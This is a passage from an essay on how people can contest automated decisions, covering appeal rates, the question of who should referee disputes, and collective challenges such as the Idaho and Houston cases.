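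Critical questions are useful against some of these tactics. If the bank argues that "most parents get their loans", the applicant can ask what that proves about her refusal. But if the bank ends the exchange by saying "we can't discuss the model", she needs a deadline and a rule that the bank loses if it does not answer. In the appeal that Dignum and colleagues propose, a representative who cannot reply loses, but someone other than the bank would have to enforce that rule.

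People who cannot examine an algorithm sometimes succeed by challenging the procedure. After Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret, people whose budgets had been cut argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. This argument helped them win a settlement in 2017 that required Idaho to replace the formula. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully carried out the settlement. The applicant may likewise find it easier to prove that nobody explained the decision or considered their letter than to prove a flaw in the scoring model.

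Other disputes ended within a year. Students forced the British government to abandon its grading algorithm in 2020, and Stanford University dropped an algorithm that had put few of its junior doctors among the first to receive Covid vaccines. In both cases, the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. Pi and colleagues argue that strong public pressure cannot make up for the lack of a workable alternative or of a body that can enforce a ruling. The applicant's bank can easily correct her case by letting a loan officer reconsider it. Reopening every earlier refusal of a parent would cost the bank far more, so it would probably resist that request more strongly.

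A remedy for one person and a change to the system can come separately. Arkansas repaid lost benefits but resisted an audit of its algorithm. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted children's access before any of the families suing it had won a remedy. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes that had attracted public attention, and most refused applicants never get that far, so the 43 cases can't be used to estimate how often challenges succeed.

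### How rarely people appeal

Health insurance in the United States is one of the few fields with official figures on appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed federal data for 2023 on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of these plans' refusals to approve a treatment in advance. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals they reconsidered. For plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in the same year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reviewed. The figures include decisions by people as well as by software.

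The 82% success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests that many people who never appealed would have won. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 82%, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 12% of them appeal, and 82% of the appeals succeed. The lender corrects 98 refusals. It would correct 120 if better arguments made every appeal succeed, and 197 if an easier process doubled the number of appeals without changing the success rate. The real gain from an easier process could be smaller, because the extra appeals might well be weaker. Still, a refusal letter with one plain question and a reply button could help more people than a sophisticated argument graph that few of them open.

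### Who should decide the appeal

Even an easy appeal needs someone to decide it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, says that AI systems "can't (and shouldn't)" referee challenges to their own decisions, because these are arguments over both facts and norms. For example, an applicant might accept every fact in her file but argue that a fair-lending norm overrides the bank's policy. Whoever chooses between the norms also needs the power to impose the result. According to Diakopoulos, courts, politics, the media and other forums that can demand answers from an institution have that power.

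AI's ability to referee depends on how capable the systems are, so this part of the claim may not last. A current language model could probably compare a letter with a payroll record as well as a busy loan officer could. Better performance would not settle whether AI *should* referee, because that is a question about authority. If the bank's model decided the appeal, the bank would be judging its own case, and the applicant could not hold the model to account for a wrong decision. Where Article 22(3) applies, she can insist on a human either way.

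The first argument for at least computer-aided adjudication is the number of automated decisions that institutions make. Dignum and colleagues ask how people can contest so many, and suggest using formal argumentation to check each decision against the institution's policy, before or after it takes effect. This would also protect people who never appeal, which a better appeal process cannot do. But if the bank's policy itself ignored parental leave, the applicant's refusal would pass the check. Christodoulos Ioannou and Loizos Michael have built a prototype arbitrator for dialogues about contested decisions.

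Human referees can fail too. Diakopoulos cites work by Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman, who say that staff can contest a system's output only if they have access to the reasons that are supposed to justify it and the authority to act on them. Diakopoulos applies the same conditions to staff who decide other people's challenges. A loan officer who sees only a score has no access to the reasons, and one whose manager penalises every departure from the score has no real authority.

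A sensible arrangement would have the software list the questions the bank has not answered, track the deadlines and recalculate whether the refusal stands. A person would decide which arguments to admit, how much to trust the letter and whether parental leave counts as a break. The bank could let the software reverse a refusal by itself when the mistake is clerical, such as another customer's debt in the file, but require a person to sign every rejection of an appeal. The applicant should then be able to take a rejected appeal to an ombudsman or regulator, because the bank has an interest in the result.

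### Challenging decisions as a group

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In Houston, the teachers' union sued over an algorithm that rated teachers' performance. The teachers argued that they could not fairly challenge their ratings because the school district's supplier kept the method secret. They obtained a favourable settlement.

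Groups can pay for lawyers and keep up pressure for years, as Diakopoulos notes. They can also see patterns that one person can't. The applicant knows only that the bank refused her. If 40 parents compared their letters, they might find that the bank had counted leave as a break for some of them but not for others, which would give them grounds to challenge the decisions as inconsistent. They could all ask the bank the same critical question and compare the answers, which an auditor could also use to choose which files to examine.

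Organising does not guarantee success. Google employees helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract, but their protests against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, failed. Pi and colleagues attribute this partly to contract terms that prevent Google from withdrawing its services. An institution can also divide a group by settling with its most determined members. For example, the bank might quietly approve the applicant's loan but keep the rule, and it would be understandable if she accepted.

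An organisation that represents many parents is better placed to insist on changing the rule. It could ask the bank to add an exception for parental leave, reopen earlier refusals and publish how many it reverses. Pi and colleagues advise people to treat carrying out a settlement as a separate stage of the dispute, because institutions often delay or narrow what they promised. The agreement should therefore name someone outside the bank to check a sample of new refusals after six months.
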